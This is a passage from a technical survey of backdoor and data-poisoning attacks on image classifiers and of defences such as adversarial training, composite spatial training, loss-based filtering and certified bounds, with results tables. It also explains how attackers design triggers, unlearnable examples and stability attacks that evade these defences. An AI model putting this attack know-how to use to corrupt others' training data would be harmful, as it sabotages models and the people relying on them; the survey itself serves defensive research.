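The proof compares the distributions of the noisy clean data and the noisy poisoned data. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, these distributions are similar, so no training procedure can produce very different votes from them. Larger triggers and more poisoned images both make the distributions easier to distinguish.

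The certified triggers are very small. Weber and colleagues tested a single altered pixel, four altered pixels and a faint noise pattern over the whole image, each with an L2 size of 0.1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size is less than half a brightness level per colour value. A typical 3×3 checkerboard has an L2 size of about 2.6. The formula also limits how many poisoned images the certificate can cover. With their CIFAR-10 settings (σ = 0.2 and 1,000 networks), even a unanimous vote can certify a trigger of size 0.1 in only about 24 images. For a single poisoned image, the largest trigger the method can certify has a size of about 0.5, which is still much smaller than the checkerboard.

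On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images. Clean accuracy fell from about 60% to 57%. Among the test images on which the backdoor had worked against an ordinary network, the vote was correct for about 43% and certified as correct for about 24%. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the certified share was between 9% and 16%. These guarantees cover attacks much weaker than those in the adversarial training experiments.

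The guarantee also does not cover changed labels. It compares the poisoned model with one trained on images without the trigger but with the attacker's labels. If the attacker stamped trucks with the trigger and labelled them "bird", the comparison model trains on unstamped trucks still labelled "bird". Weber and colleagues state that label flipping can still harm the model. A full certificate against dirty-label poisoning would have to limit the effect of both the trigger and the changed labels.

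Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023) add in the conference version of *RAB* that a defender who wants a certificate must control the training and know upper limits on the trigger's size and the number of poisoned examples. A defender can still train with RAB without knowing those limits, but gets no guarantee. The proof does not apply to adversarial training because it requires noise with a known distribution that does not depend on the data, whereas PGD calculates each perturbation from the image and the current network.

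### Watermarks and trigger strength

Two more recent theories concern backdoors and robustness, but neither proves that adversarial training strengthens or suppresses a planted trigger.

The main theorem of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* is that every learning task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. A watermark here is a backdoor that a model's owner builds in so that secret test inputs can later identify the model. A defence is a way to train a model to answer an attacker's inputs accurately or flag them as suspicious. A transferable attack produces inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every defender with limited computing power.

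Nobody poisons the defender's training data in this setting, and the defence can use any training method. The secret inputs must be hard to distinguish from ordinary data, which excludes an obvious checkerboard pattern. The theorem therefore does not support the trade-off that Weng and colleagues proposed. It allows a task to have both a watermark and a defence, and the paper constructs such tasks, although the watermark is secure only against adversaries with limited computation.

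Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, do study poisoned training data, but under ordinary training. Their model is a regularised linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds of points, with the number of dimensions comparable to the number of examples. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $a$ to some examples and flips their labels. At test time the trigger's strength is fixed, as it might be for a sticker of a given size. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the classes, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction is approximately

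$$\frac{A\,a}{B+C\,a^2},$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$. It peaks at $a=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. A very strong training trigger needs only a small weight to produce the attacker's label, and with that small weight the weaker test trigger has little effect. Clean accuracy rises with the training strength, and the most damaging triggers lie in directions where ordinary data vary least. Flynn and colleagues saw the same three effects in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

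Adversarial training changes the problem that Flynn and colleagues solved. As in the earlier linear example, L∞ perturbations cancel more of a trigger spread over many pixels than of one concentrated in a few, so the most damaging direction may differ from the one they found. The best trigger strength for the attacker to use in training may also be higher, since perturbations can cancel a weak trigger, but their theorems do not cover adversarial training.

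## Defences that change the perturbation or filter the data first

Adversarial training with an L∞ budget suppresses most faint triggers but not strong patches, and a defender rarely knows which kind of trigger to expect. The defender can train on other perturbations that damage patches, or remove the patched images first and rely on adversarial training for the faint triggers.

### Moving pixels

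Gao and colleagues damage patches with spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values. A flow field $w$ tells each pixel of the new image which point of the original to take its colour from. If the point falls between pixels, the new pixel gets a weighted average of the neighbours. Training searches for the field that raises the loss most:

$$w^{*}=\arg\max_{\|w-\gamma\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_s}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x,w)),\,y\big).$$

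$T$ applies the field to the image, γ is the field that leaves every pixel in place, and $\varepsilon_s$ limits how far a pixel can move. The experiments use values of $\varepsilon_s$ from 0.025 to 0.1. If image coordinates go from −1 to 1, as is common in image software, 0.025 is 0.4 of a pixel on a CIFAR-10 image.

Moving an image by a fraction of a pixel can nearly erase a fine checkerboard but barely changes a large, faint picture. If a checkerboard of one-pixel black and white squares moves 0.4 of a pixel sideways, each white square becomes 60% white and each black square 40% white, so the contrast falls from 100% to 20%. Moving it down by the same distance as well reduces the contrast to 4%.

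At a budget of 0.025, spatial training lowered the ASR of BadNets from 100% to about 3%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Whole-image triggers mostly survived. Blended kept most of its effect, and even a budget of 0.1 did not remove it. SIN, the faint-stripe attack, also survived. WaNet is the exception, perhaps because its trigger moves pixels slightly, much as the training perturbations do.

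Gao and colleagues also found that increasing the budget in spatial training did not strengthen a clean-label patch, whereas in L∞ training a larger budget does strengthen it over a middle range.

The amount of poison still matters. Against clean-label BadNets, a budget of 0.025 or 0.05 worked well at the poisoning rates Gao and colleagues tried. Dirty-label BadNets needed 0.075, and even that failed to stop the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 10%. They argue that attackers can rarely alter so much data, and cite earlier work in which a rate of 0.01% was enough for an attack to succeed. But an attacker who expects spatial training has a reason to use more poison than an ordinary attack needs.

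They also tried perceptual adversarial training, which limits how much an image's features in a neural network change, rather than how much its pixels change. It stopped WaNet but did not destroy patch triggers, and BadNets and LC still worked when it was added to L∞ training. Every combination that handled all four attacks included perturbations that move pixels.

### Composite adversarial training

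Composite adversarial training (CAT) applies both kinds of perturbation to every training image, one after the other. The 2023 version also mixes in some random perturbation to recover clean accuracy. For each image $x$ with label $y$, it works as follows:

1. Find the worst flow field $w^*$ within the spatial budget $\varepsilon_s$.
2. Mix it with a random field τ, whose coordinates each differ from those of γ by $\varepsilon_s$ in a random direction, and apply the result: $x' = T\big(x,\ \beta w^* + (1-\beta)\tau\big)$.
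3. Starting from $x'$, find the worst L∞ perturbation $u$ within the budget $\varepsilon_l$.
4. Mix it with a random perturbation $v$, whose values are all $+\varepsilon_l$ or $-\varepsilon_l$: $x'' = x' + \beta u + (1-\beta)v$.
5. Update the network on $x''$ with the label $y$.

The published equation for step 4 adds the perturbation to $x$ instead of $x'$. This must be a misprint, since adding it to $x$ would discard the pixel movements.

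The relaxation parameter β sets how much of the perturbation is adversarial. When $u$ changes a colour value by the full budget, the mixed change is $\varepsilon_l$ if the random part has the same sign and $(2\beta-1)\varepsilon_l$ if it doesn't. The smaller change is 60% of the budget at β = 0.8, the setting Gao and colleagues chose, but 20% at β = 0.6. This may be why β = 0.6 usually failed when they tested each perturbation separately. CAT with β at 0.9 or 1 also suppressed the backdoors, but with slightly lower clean accuracy.

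The 2022 version had no random part and used budgets of 2/255 for L∞ and 0.025 for movement. The 2023 version doubled both budgets, to 4/255 and 0.05. The results of the two versions are therefore not interchangeable.

The table gives the 2022 averages over seven triggers: three BadNets patches, LC, two Blended patterns and WaNet. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the network guided by a second network. Both methods repair a trained model and need clean images. DPSGD limits each example's influence on training and adds noise. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) picks out examples with suspiciously low loss early in training, then makes the network unlearn them.

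| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% | 97.24% | 75.89% | 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 60.29% | 43.90% |
| NAD | 88.20% | 7.77% | 61.80% | 20.80% |
| DPSGD | 70.74% | 75.51% | 23.24% | 48.00% |
| ABL | 80.48% | 61.16% | 64.32% | 45.09% |
| CAT | 81.60% | 2.44% | 56.18% | 5.46% |

CAT has the lowest ASR on both datasets, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. A defender with some clean images might prefer NAD on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy is nearly seven points higher than CAT's and its ASR is about five points higher. Despite its low average ASR on CIFAR-100, CAT left an ASR of 22.88% when the Blended pattern was random noise, while fine-pruning and ABL both brought the ASR below 1%.

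ABL's results depend heavily on the poisoning rate. In this comparison, where 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, ABL left BadNets with an ASR of 94.28%. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 0.37% with 10% poisoned. They also found that the loss gap between poisoned and clean images, which ABL relies on, is clear at 10% and disappears at 1%. A comparison at a higher rate would probably have favoured ABL more and CAT less.

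CAT has two known weaknesses, high poisoning rates and the SIN attack. In the 2023 tests, with 5% or 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, CAT greatly lowered the ASR of BadNets but did not remove the backdoor. SIN was the only one of six attacks on CIFAR-10 whose ASR CAT did not bring to about 10% or less. Both weaknesses could have been predicted from how each perturbation performs alone. Pixel movement doesn't remove SIN, and L∞ training needed a budget of 12/255 to do so, three times what CAT uses. Larger budgets might fix both weaknesses, but clean accuracy would fall further. CAT also takes a lot of compute to train, because it runs two searches for every image.

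### Filtering out the strong triggers

Zhao and Wressnegger avoid the second perturbation by removing strong triggers from the data. Their defence, A-ABL, has three stages:

1. Train a network normally on all the data for 20 passes. It learns the real classes and any backdoor.
2. Attack every training image with a five-step version of FGSM at a budget of 2/255 (1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet). Drop the images on which the loss stays low, and keep those the attack easily disrupts.
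3. Train a new network on the remaining images with PGD at a budget of 8/255.

The filter relies on the finding, described earlier, that strong triggers survive small perturbations. It uses Otsu's method to choose the cut-off, finding the threshold that best separates two clusters of values, so the defender doesn't need to know the poisoning rate.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 data at each stage of the defence. The poisoning rates are the same as in the earlier comparison of seven attacks (10% for every attack except CLB).

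| Attack | Data kept | Poison in kept data | ASR, ordinary training on kept data | ASR, adversarial training on kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.34% | 0.13% | 4.53% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | 76.98% | 0.06% | 1.56% | 1.44% |
| CLB | 84.78% | 0.00% | 0.63% | 0.59% |
| IAB | 82.79% | 0.32% | 99.93% | 6.88% |
| Blended | 90.00% | 10.04% | 99.95% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 90.00% | 10.49% | 100.00% | 4.94% |
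| WaNet | 86.27% | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.31% |

The filter accounts for nearly all of the protection against BadNets, Trojan and CLB. It doesn't help against the three faint triggers, since removing images at random would also leave about 10% poison, and WaNet's share of the data rises slightly after filtering. Adversarial training suppresses the poison that remains, and the average final ASR is 3.00%, compared with 59.19% for adversarial training on the unfiltered data. Only IAB needs both the filter and adversarial training.

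The average ASR was 1.29% on GTSRB and 1.83% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy was 82.90%, about half a point below adversarial training without the filter, and robust accuracy was 47.15%. A defender who already wants a robust network therefore gives up very little clean accuracy by adding the filter. A defender who only wants to stop backdoors gives up more, because three of the four other training-time defences in the comparison kept clean accuracy at 90% or above. But each of those four failed on at least one trigger, with an ASR above 55%.

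A-ABL also works at patch poisoning rates that are difficult for CAT. With 20% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was 1.63% for BadNets and 2.54% for Trojan. More poison makes a patch easier to learn in the first stage, which should help the filter find it.

The filter also discards clean data. It kept only 49.36% of the images in an unpoisoned copy of GTSRB, although final clean accuracy fell only from 89.27% to 87.43%. Traffic signs are simple and vary little, so many clean images probably resist a small perturbation just as patched ones do. Losing half the images might reduce accuracy more on a dataset with few examples of some classes.

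### Isolating and relabelling suspects

*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a similar filter, called AIBD, but does not follow it with adversarial training. AIBD first trains a network on the poisoned data. It then attacks each training image with PGD, counts the steps until the prediction changes, and flags the images that need the most steps as suspected poison.

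AIBD keeps the suspected poisoned images but relabels each with the class the network predicts after a successful PGD attack. For a truck labelled "bird", the perturbation has to override the trigger's effect, and the network may then recognise the truck. For each of six backdoor attacks, at least 40% of the perturbed poisoned images regained their true label. The others got a different wrong label, which still breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

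The defender does not know how many images to isolate, so AIBD starts with the top 20% and lowers the share by two percentage points at a time. It retrains the network each time and stops when clean accuracy is close to that of the original, infected network, which presumably means it is no longer relabelling large numbers of clean images.

The average ASR over six attacks was 0.33% on CIFAR-10 and 0.08% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85%, less than two points below the undefended networks. The undefended networks reached only 87% because Yin and colleagues trained without the usual crops and flips, which can weaken triggers. Across five CIFAR-10 attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, AIBD isolated 98.35% of the poisoned images and 1.35% of the clean ones. At these rates, it would miss about 80 of 5,000 poisoned images and put wrong labels on about 600 of 45,000 clean ones.

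Relabelling contributed to these results, but less than isolation did. With random labels for the suspects, the average ASR was 1.26% and clean accuracy was 83.24%. With the unlearning step from ABL, they were 2.77% and 78.52%. The method worked less well at a poisoning rate of 1%, where the network learns the trigger less thoroughly and poisoned images are harder to tell from clean ones.

AIBD and A-ABL rest on observations that partly conflict. Yin and colleagues found that changing a network's prediction takes more PGD steps for images poisoned with Blended or WaNet than for clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger found that a perturbation of 2/255 disrupts these poisoned images as easily as clean ones, so their filter leaves them in. The measurements differ, since AIBD ranks images by the number of steps and A-ABL checks the loss at one small budget. The AIBD networks were also trained without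 crops and flips, which may have let them learn faint triggers more firmly. Neither paper tests its filter in the other's set-up, so it is unclear how much AIBD's success on faint triggers depends on the training recipe.

It is also unclear how well AIBD handles clean-label poison. A patched bird labelled "bird" already has the right label, and a successful adversarial example always gets a different one. Relabelling would therefore corrupt part of the target class, though it would also weaken the trigger's link to that class. AIBD reportedly recovered the true labels in all six attacks, which could not have happened with clean labels. The tests therefore seem to have used dirty labels throughout, even for the sinusoidal attack, which normally leaves labels unchanged.

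### Training on poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, modify adversarial training to use the same kind of perturbation as a poisoning attacker. They perturb some images so that training on them would make the network misclassify other images, whereas ordinary adversarial training perturbs an image so that the network misclassifies that same image.

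The main application is targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants one particular test image to get a chosen wrong label. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a truck to be classified as "bird". The attacker slightly alters some bird images in the training set, and at test time uses the truck photograph unaltered. In the gradient-matching attack, the attacker chooses the alterations so that training on the altered birds moves the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the truck labelled "bird" would.

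The defence imitates this attack in every training batch:

1. Split the batch at random into images to poison and images to treat as targets. In the main experiments, each image has a 75% chance of going into the first group.
2. Give the targets a malicious label, the most common label among the images to poison.
3. Take five steps of the poisoning attack, changing the first group so that the network would learn the malicious label for the targets.
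4. Train on both groups with their original, correct labels.

The original gradient-matching attack takes 250 steps. The defender needs fewer because it can attack the exact network in training, while an attacker has to work with a substitute.

Training on gradient-matching poisons lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 0% on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took more than four hours instead of 16 minutes. Each success rate for targeted poisoning comes from 20 trials, so the true rate behind a result of zero could still be as high as about 14%. The same defence lowered the success rate of an older attack, MetaPoison, from 69.5% to 10%.

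Geiping and colleagues also compared defences when the victim retrains only a network's last layer on poisoned data. Without a defence, the attack they used, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded every time. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut its success rate to 5%, with a clean accuracy of 77.8%. Training on poisons cut it to 10% and kept clean accuracy at 88.6%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two filters that failed on clean-label patches in Weng and colleagues' tests, did best here. Both stopped every attack with clean accuracy above 91%, but they had an advantage because Geiping and colleagues set them up with the exact number of poisoned images.

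For backdoors, the results depend on what the attacker does to the training images. The hidden-trigger attack makes only small L∞ changes to them, and the patch first appears at test time. The defence lowered this attack's success rate from 55.6% to 3.3% when it again trained on gradient-matching poisons, but only to 24.8% when it trained on poisons from the hidden-trigger attack itself.

Visible patches were harder to stop. Geiping and colleagues put a 4×4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from one class. The defender then trained with patches of its own.

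| Patches added in training | ASR, checkerboard | ASR, logo | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | about 92% | 17 minutes |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | about 92% | 20 minutes |
| Optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.7% | 79.9% | about 92% | about 6 hours |
| Cut from another training image | 25.8% | 25.6% | about 91% | 17 minutes |

The best defence here is equivalent to cutmix and uses no adversarial search. Gao and colleagues found the opposite, that worst-case perturbations beat random ones. Geiping and colleagues note that the worst patch seems hard to find by optimisation, so their search may have done badly. Their result does agree with Gao and colleagues' separate test of cutmix on clean-label BadNets. The attack still succeeds about 26% of the time, far more often than against CAT or A-ABL, although the patches, labels and poisoning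 rates differ. But the defence sacrifices almost no clean accuracy and adds almost no training time.

### Attackers who know the defence

All of these defences might do worse against an attacker who has read about them than they do against attacks designed before them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that researchers almost never test defences against such an attacker. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet, and clean-label attacks were rare. When Abad and colleagues re-ran a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

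CAT and A-ABL were tested on a wider variety of attacks than that, including strong and faint triggers and at least one clean-label attack. The tests against informed attackers are weaker. The attack that Gao and colleagues designed against adversarial training in 2022 failed, but it was not very strong against ordinary training either, and they ran it only against L∞ training. Neither version of the paper tests spatial training or CAT against an attack designed to defeat it.

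A solid block of one bright colour would be a simple candidate. Moving it by less than a pixel blurs its edges but leaves the inside unchanged, and an L∞ perturbation of 4 levels hardly affects it. The patches in the CIFAR-10 tests were mostly checkerboards, which are unusually easy to ruin by moving pixels. But spatial training also worked against the Trojan patch, so the checkerboards' fine black-and-white pattern may not fully explain why the defence succeeded.

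Zhao and Wressnegger don't report testing A-ABL against an attacker who knows the defence, and the known effects of clean labels suggest one such test. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Weng and colleagues' clean-label patch on CIFAR-10 rarely worked after ordinary training but usually worked after adversarial training. A-ABL's first stage uses ordinary training, so it would barely learn such a patch. Most of the patched birds would then be about as easy to perturb as other birds, and the filter would keep them. The third stage would train adversarially on that data at 8/255, the same budget Weng and colleagues used. The CLB result doesn't rule this out, because CLB perturbs its images so that ordinary training learns the trigger.

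The same patch would be less of a threat to AIBD, which has no adversarial training stage that could strengthen the patch. An attacker could look for poison that flips after few PGD steps, but the main AIBD paper includes no adaptive attacks.

Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker much more knowledge in their targeted attacks. The attacker knows the defence and its settings, and trains a substitute network with it before making the poison. Where the victim starts from a pretrained network, the attacker has that exact network. The attacks behind the low success rates above used this knowledge wherever they could. Geiping and colleagues also tried applying the defence's perturbations while optimising the poison, but this weakened the attack. Their patch tests were less demanding because the attacker used a fixed patch that was not adapted to the defence.

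An attacker can also make the backdoor depend on a perturbation at test time. Liu, Khalil and colleagues built such an attack, AdvTrojan, in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*. The infected network resists adversarial examples on ordinary images, and the trigger alone does not change its prediction. But when the trigger is present, the network becomes as easy to fool as a normally trained one, so a small adversarial perturbation produces the wrong answer.

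To plant this behaviour, the attacker adds triggered images, with and without perturbations, to the training data and labels them with the predictions of an ordinary, non-robust network. The victim's network learns to copy that network's weaknesses whenever the trigger is present. Neither measuring robust accuracy on clean test images nor testing the trigger alone would reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues report success rates close to 100% in most of their experiments, including against Neural Cleanse and certified robustness bounds. Those defences neither filter the training data by how well it resists perturbation nor train on images with moved pixels, so AdvTrojan remains untested against A-ABL and CAT.

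## Poisoning that uses no trigger

Availability poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker alters training data to make the model worse in general, whereas a backdoor attacker wants the model to work normally until the trigger appears. A company might poison the data on its website to sabotage a competitor that scrapes it. Someone who publishes photographs might poison them to stop others from training on them, and researchers call data altered for that purpose "unlearnable examples". *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "delusive attacks" and "generalization attacks" among the other names for this kind of poisoning.

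The attacker usually changes every training image slightly and leaves the labels correct. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the same faint random pattern to every image in a class, with a different pattern for each class. The patterns predict the labels perfectly and are easier to learn than the appearance of the objects, so an ordinary network learns the patterns instead. Test images don't contain the patterns, so the network can only guess their classes. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, found that such patterns lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 10.1%, about chance level, although no colour value changed by more than 8 levels.

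An attacker can also compute the changes with a trained network, for example by perturbing each dog picture until the network classifies it as a cat. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) proposes that a network trained on these pictures learns to associate cat features with the label "dog". Such a network fitted the perturbed pictures almost perfectly but was as inaccurate on the original versions as on new pictures. Filtering doesn't help against either attack, because removing the poisoned images would leave no training set.

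### A bound on the damage

Adversarial training is a natural defence here because the original image is itself a small perturbation of the poisoned one. Suppose the attacker moves each image by at most ε and the defender trains with the same budget. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of original data and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the distribution of poisoned data. Tao and colleagues prove that every classifier $f$ satisfies

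$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The left side is the loss on original data, which the defender cares about but can't measure. The right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the poisoned data. The inequality follows almost directly from the fact that each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the maximum on the right includes the original.

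The bound holds for any type of classifier and any number of classes, even if the attacker has poisoned every image. It is useful only under three conditions:

- The attacker leaves the labels alone.
- The perturbation set covers the poison, in both the size and the kind of change.
- The network reaches a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks get about half of all images wrong under attack, so the bound would still allow them to misclassify about half of the clean images.

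The bound is consistent with the finding that adversarial training strengthens patch backdoors. It limits the loss only on clean images, and a network with a checkerboard backdoor classifies those well.

### How much accuracy adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training recovers far more accuracy than the bound guarantees. The table gives clean accuracy for ResNet-18 networks that Tao and colleagues trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The poison and the training perturbations both had an L∞ budget of 8/255. A "helpful" perturbation makes an image easier for a normally trained network to classify correctly.

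| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Noise from a trained autoencoder | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |
| Adversarial, different for each image | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Helpful, different for each image | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Adversarial, one per class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
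| Helpful, one per class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| Random pattern, one per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

After adversarial training, every poisoned network came within 2.4 points of the accuracy of the network trained adversarially on clean data. Most of the remaining accuracy loss is the drop that adversarial training usually causes, about nine points here. Random noise of the same size barely helped, much as Gao and colleagues found with faint triggers.

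Adversarial training can counter the poison even with a perturbation budget smaller than the poison's. In a separate test with L2 poison of size 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for the computed perturbations that were the same for every image in a class, and 0.25 for those that differed between images. A budget of 0.1 largely removed the effect of the random patterns.

The kind of perturbation matters too, as it does for patches. Tao and colleagues also used a two-class dataset in which each image is a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both halves predict the label, but ordinary networks rely on the digit alone. When the test digits were random, a normally trained VGG-16 had an accuracy of 49.1%. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.3 over the whole image, which earlier researchers had tried, raised this to only 51.6%. When Tao and colleagues instead let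 the training perturbations change the digit freely but not the photograph, accuracy rose to 91.2%.

### Robust unlearnable examples

Attackers responded by designing poison for a victim who trains adversarially. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) started from error-minimising noise, an earlier method that makes each image so easy to classify that its loss is very low, which is meant to leave the network little to learn. Adversarial training defeats this noise because adversarial perturbations raise the loss again.

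Fu and colleagues therefore choose the noise $p$ for each image to keep the loss low even after an adversary has added a perturbation $q$. The attacker's own network, with parameters θ, learns to minimise the sum over all images of

$$L(x,y;\theta)=\min_{\|p\|\le\varepsilon_p}\ \max_{\|q\|\le\varepsilon_q}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+p+q),\,y\big).$$

The poison budget is $\varepsilon_p$, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the training budget that the poison should withstand. Fu and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon_p$ must be larger than $\varepsilon_q$. Otherwise the adversary can cancel the poison $p$ by choosing $q=-p$, which restores the original image, so the worst-case loss is at least the loss on that image. The bound of Tao and colleagues uses the same cancellation.

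The main experiments therefore used a poison budget of 8/255 and training budgets of at most 4/255. With a training budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with clean data, 88.6% with the older error-minimising noise and 48.2% with the robust version. The robust noise lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 27.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.6% to 41.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

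To get these results, Fu and colleagues had to simulate the victim's random crops and flips while computing the noise. Without that step, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 89.4%, so the noise had no effect. The noise transferred poorly to DenseNet-121, one of the five network types, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by less than two points.

The protection is also weaker when some of the data are clean, as is normal when people can alter only their own photographs. With noise on 80% of the CIFAR-10 images and a training budget of 4/255, the network reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% when trained on the clean 20% alone, so it learned a good deal from the "unlearnable" images. With a training budget of 2/255, the protected images added nothing.

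Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, found that the noise can be computed without the inner adversary. They conclude that the method works because the attacker's network is robust. Their version, stable error-minimising noise (SEM), keeps that robust network but tests the noise against random perturbations, which take much less computation than adversarial ones.

### Stability attacks

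In the table of recovered accuracies, adversarial training with helpful perturbations that differed between images gave 86.7% clean accuracy, more than it gave on clean data. This was an early sign of another problem. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that helpful perturbations can make an adversarially trained network less robust while its clean accuracy rises. They call this a stability attack.

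They explain it with a two-class model in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature has mean $y$, and $d$ weak features each have mean $\eta y$, with $\eta$ much smaller than 1. All have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A classifier for clean data should weight each feature in proportion to its mean, because many weak features together are informative. But an adversary who can shift each feature by $2\eta$ can reverse the means of all the weak ones, so a robust classifier should use only the strong feature.

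For data like these, a short calculation gives the linear classifier with the fewest errors against an L∞ adversary of budget $r$. If feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i y$ in the training data, its weight is proportional to

$$w_i=\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_i)\,\max\big(|\mu_i|-r,\;0\big).$$

Adversarial training therefore subtracts $r$ from the strength of every feature and drops those whose strength is $r$ or less. The attacker can exploit this by making weak features look stronger than they are. The table uses η = 0.1 and an attacker who can shift each feature by ε = 0.2.

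| Training data | Strong feature's mean | Each weak feature's mean | Training budget | Weights (strong, weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8, 0 |
| Shifted away from the label | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0 |
| Shifted towards the label | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1, 0.1 |
| Shifted towards the label | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9, 0 |

Shifting features away from the label is harmless because adversarial training still removes the weak ones. Shifting them towards the label exactly cancels the effect of adversarial training with a budget of 0.2, which then produces the same non-robust classifier as ordinary training on clean data. With 300 weak features and σ = 1/3, this classifier is almost always right on clean inputs, but it is right less than 1% of the time when an adversary can shift each feature by 0.2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right about 99% of the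 time under the same attack.

The defender can restore robustness, as in the last row of the table, by removing the weak features, which requires a training budget of at least ε + η (0.3 here). Tao and colleagues also prove that 2ε is enough for any data distribution and any poison of size ε. The poison moves each image by at most ε, and a test-time adversary can move the original by another ε, so every image the network must classify correctly lies within 2ε of a training image. As with the earlier bound, the network must still achieve a low worst-case loss at that budget.

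In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker computed helpful perturbations of up to 8/255 using a slightly robust network, adversarially trained at 2/255. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on clean test images and against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
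| Clean | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Stability attack | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Stability attack | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

Four older poisons, designed to lower clean accuracy, left accuracy against AutoAttack between 44.8% and 47.3%. The stability attack lowered accuracy against AutoAttack by more than 11 points but raised clean accuracy by six, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets and with five other network designs.

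Increasing the training budget to 14/255 restored robustness, as the theory suggests, while adding noise, smoothing or other augmentations at 8/255 helped less. The larger budget lowered clean accuracy by about eight points compared with the poisoned network, or two compared with normal adversarial training on clean data. The best budget was between 1.5ε and 1.75ε for the three training methods tested, but a defender who doesn't know the poison's size would have to search for the best budget, and each trial is a full run of adversarial training.

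The attack also depends on control of nearly the whole dataset. Robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 50.6% on fully clean data, 37.6% when the attacker altered every image, and 47.0% when 40% of the images were clean. When only 10% were clean, training on those alone gave 30.7%, and adding the poisoned images raised it to 41.5%, so the poisoned images still helped, though less than clean ones would have.

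### Entangled features

Robust unlearnable examples need a poison budget larger than the training budget, and stability attacks leave clean accuracy intact. Until 2023, researchers generally agreed that poison could hardly lower an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy if the training budget was at least as large as the poison budget. *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) challenged this view with an attack called EntF. With both budgets at 8/255, EntF lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, about seven times as much as earlier attacks.

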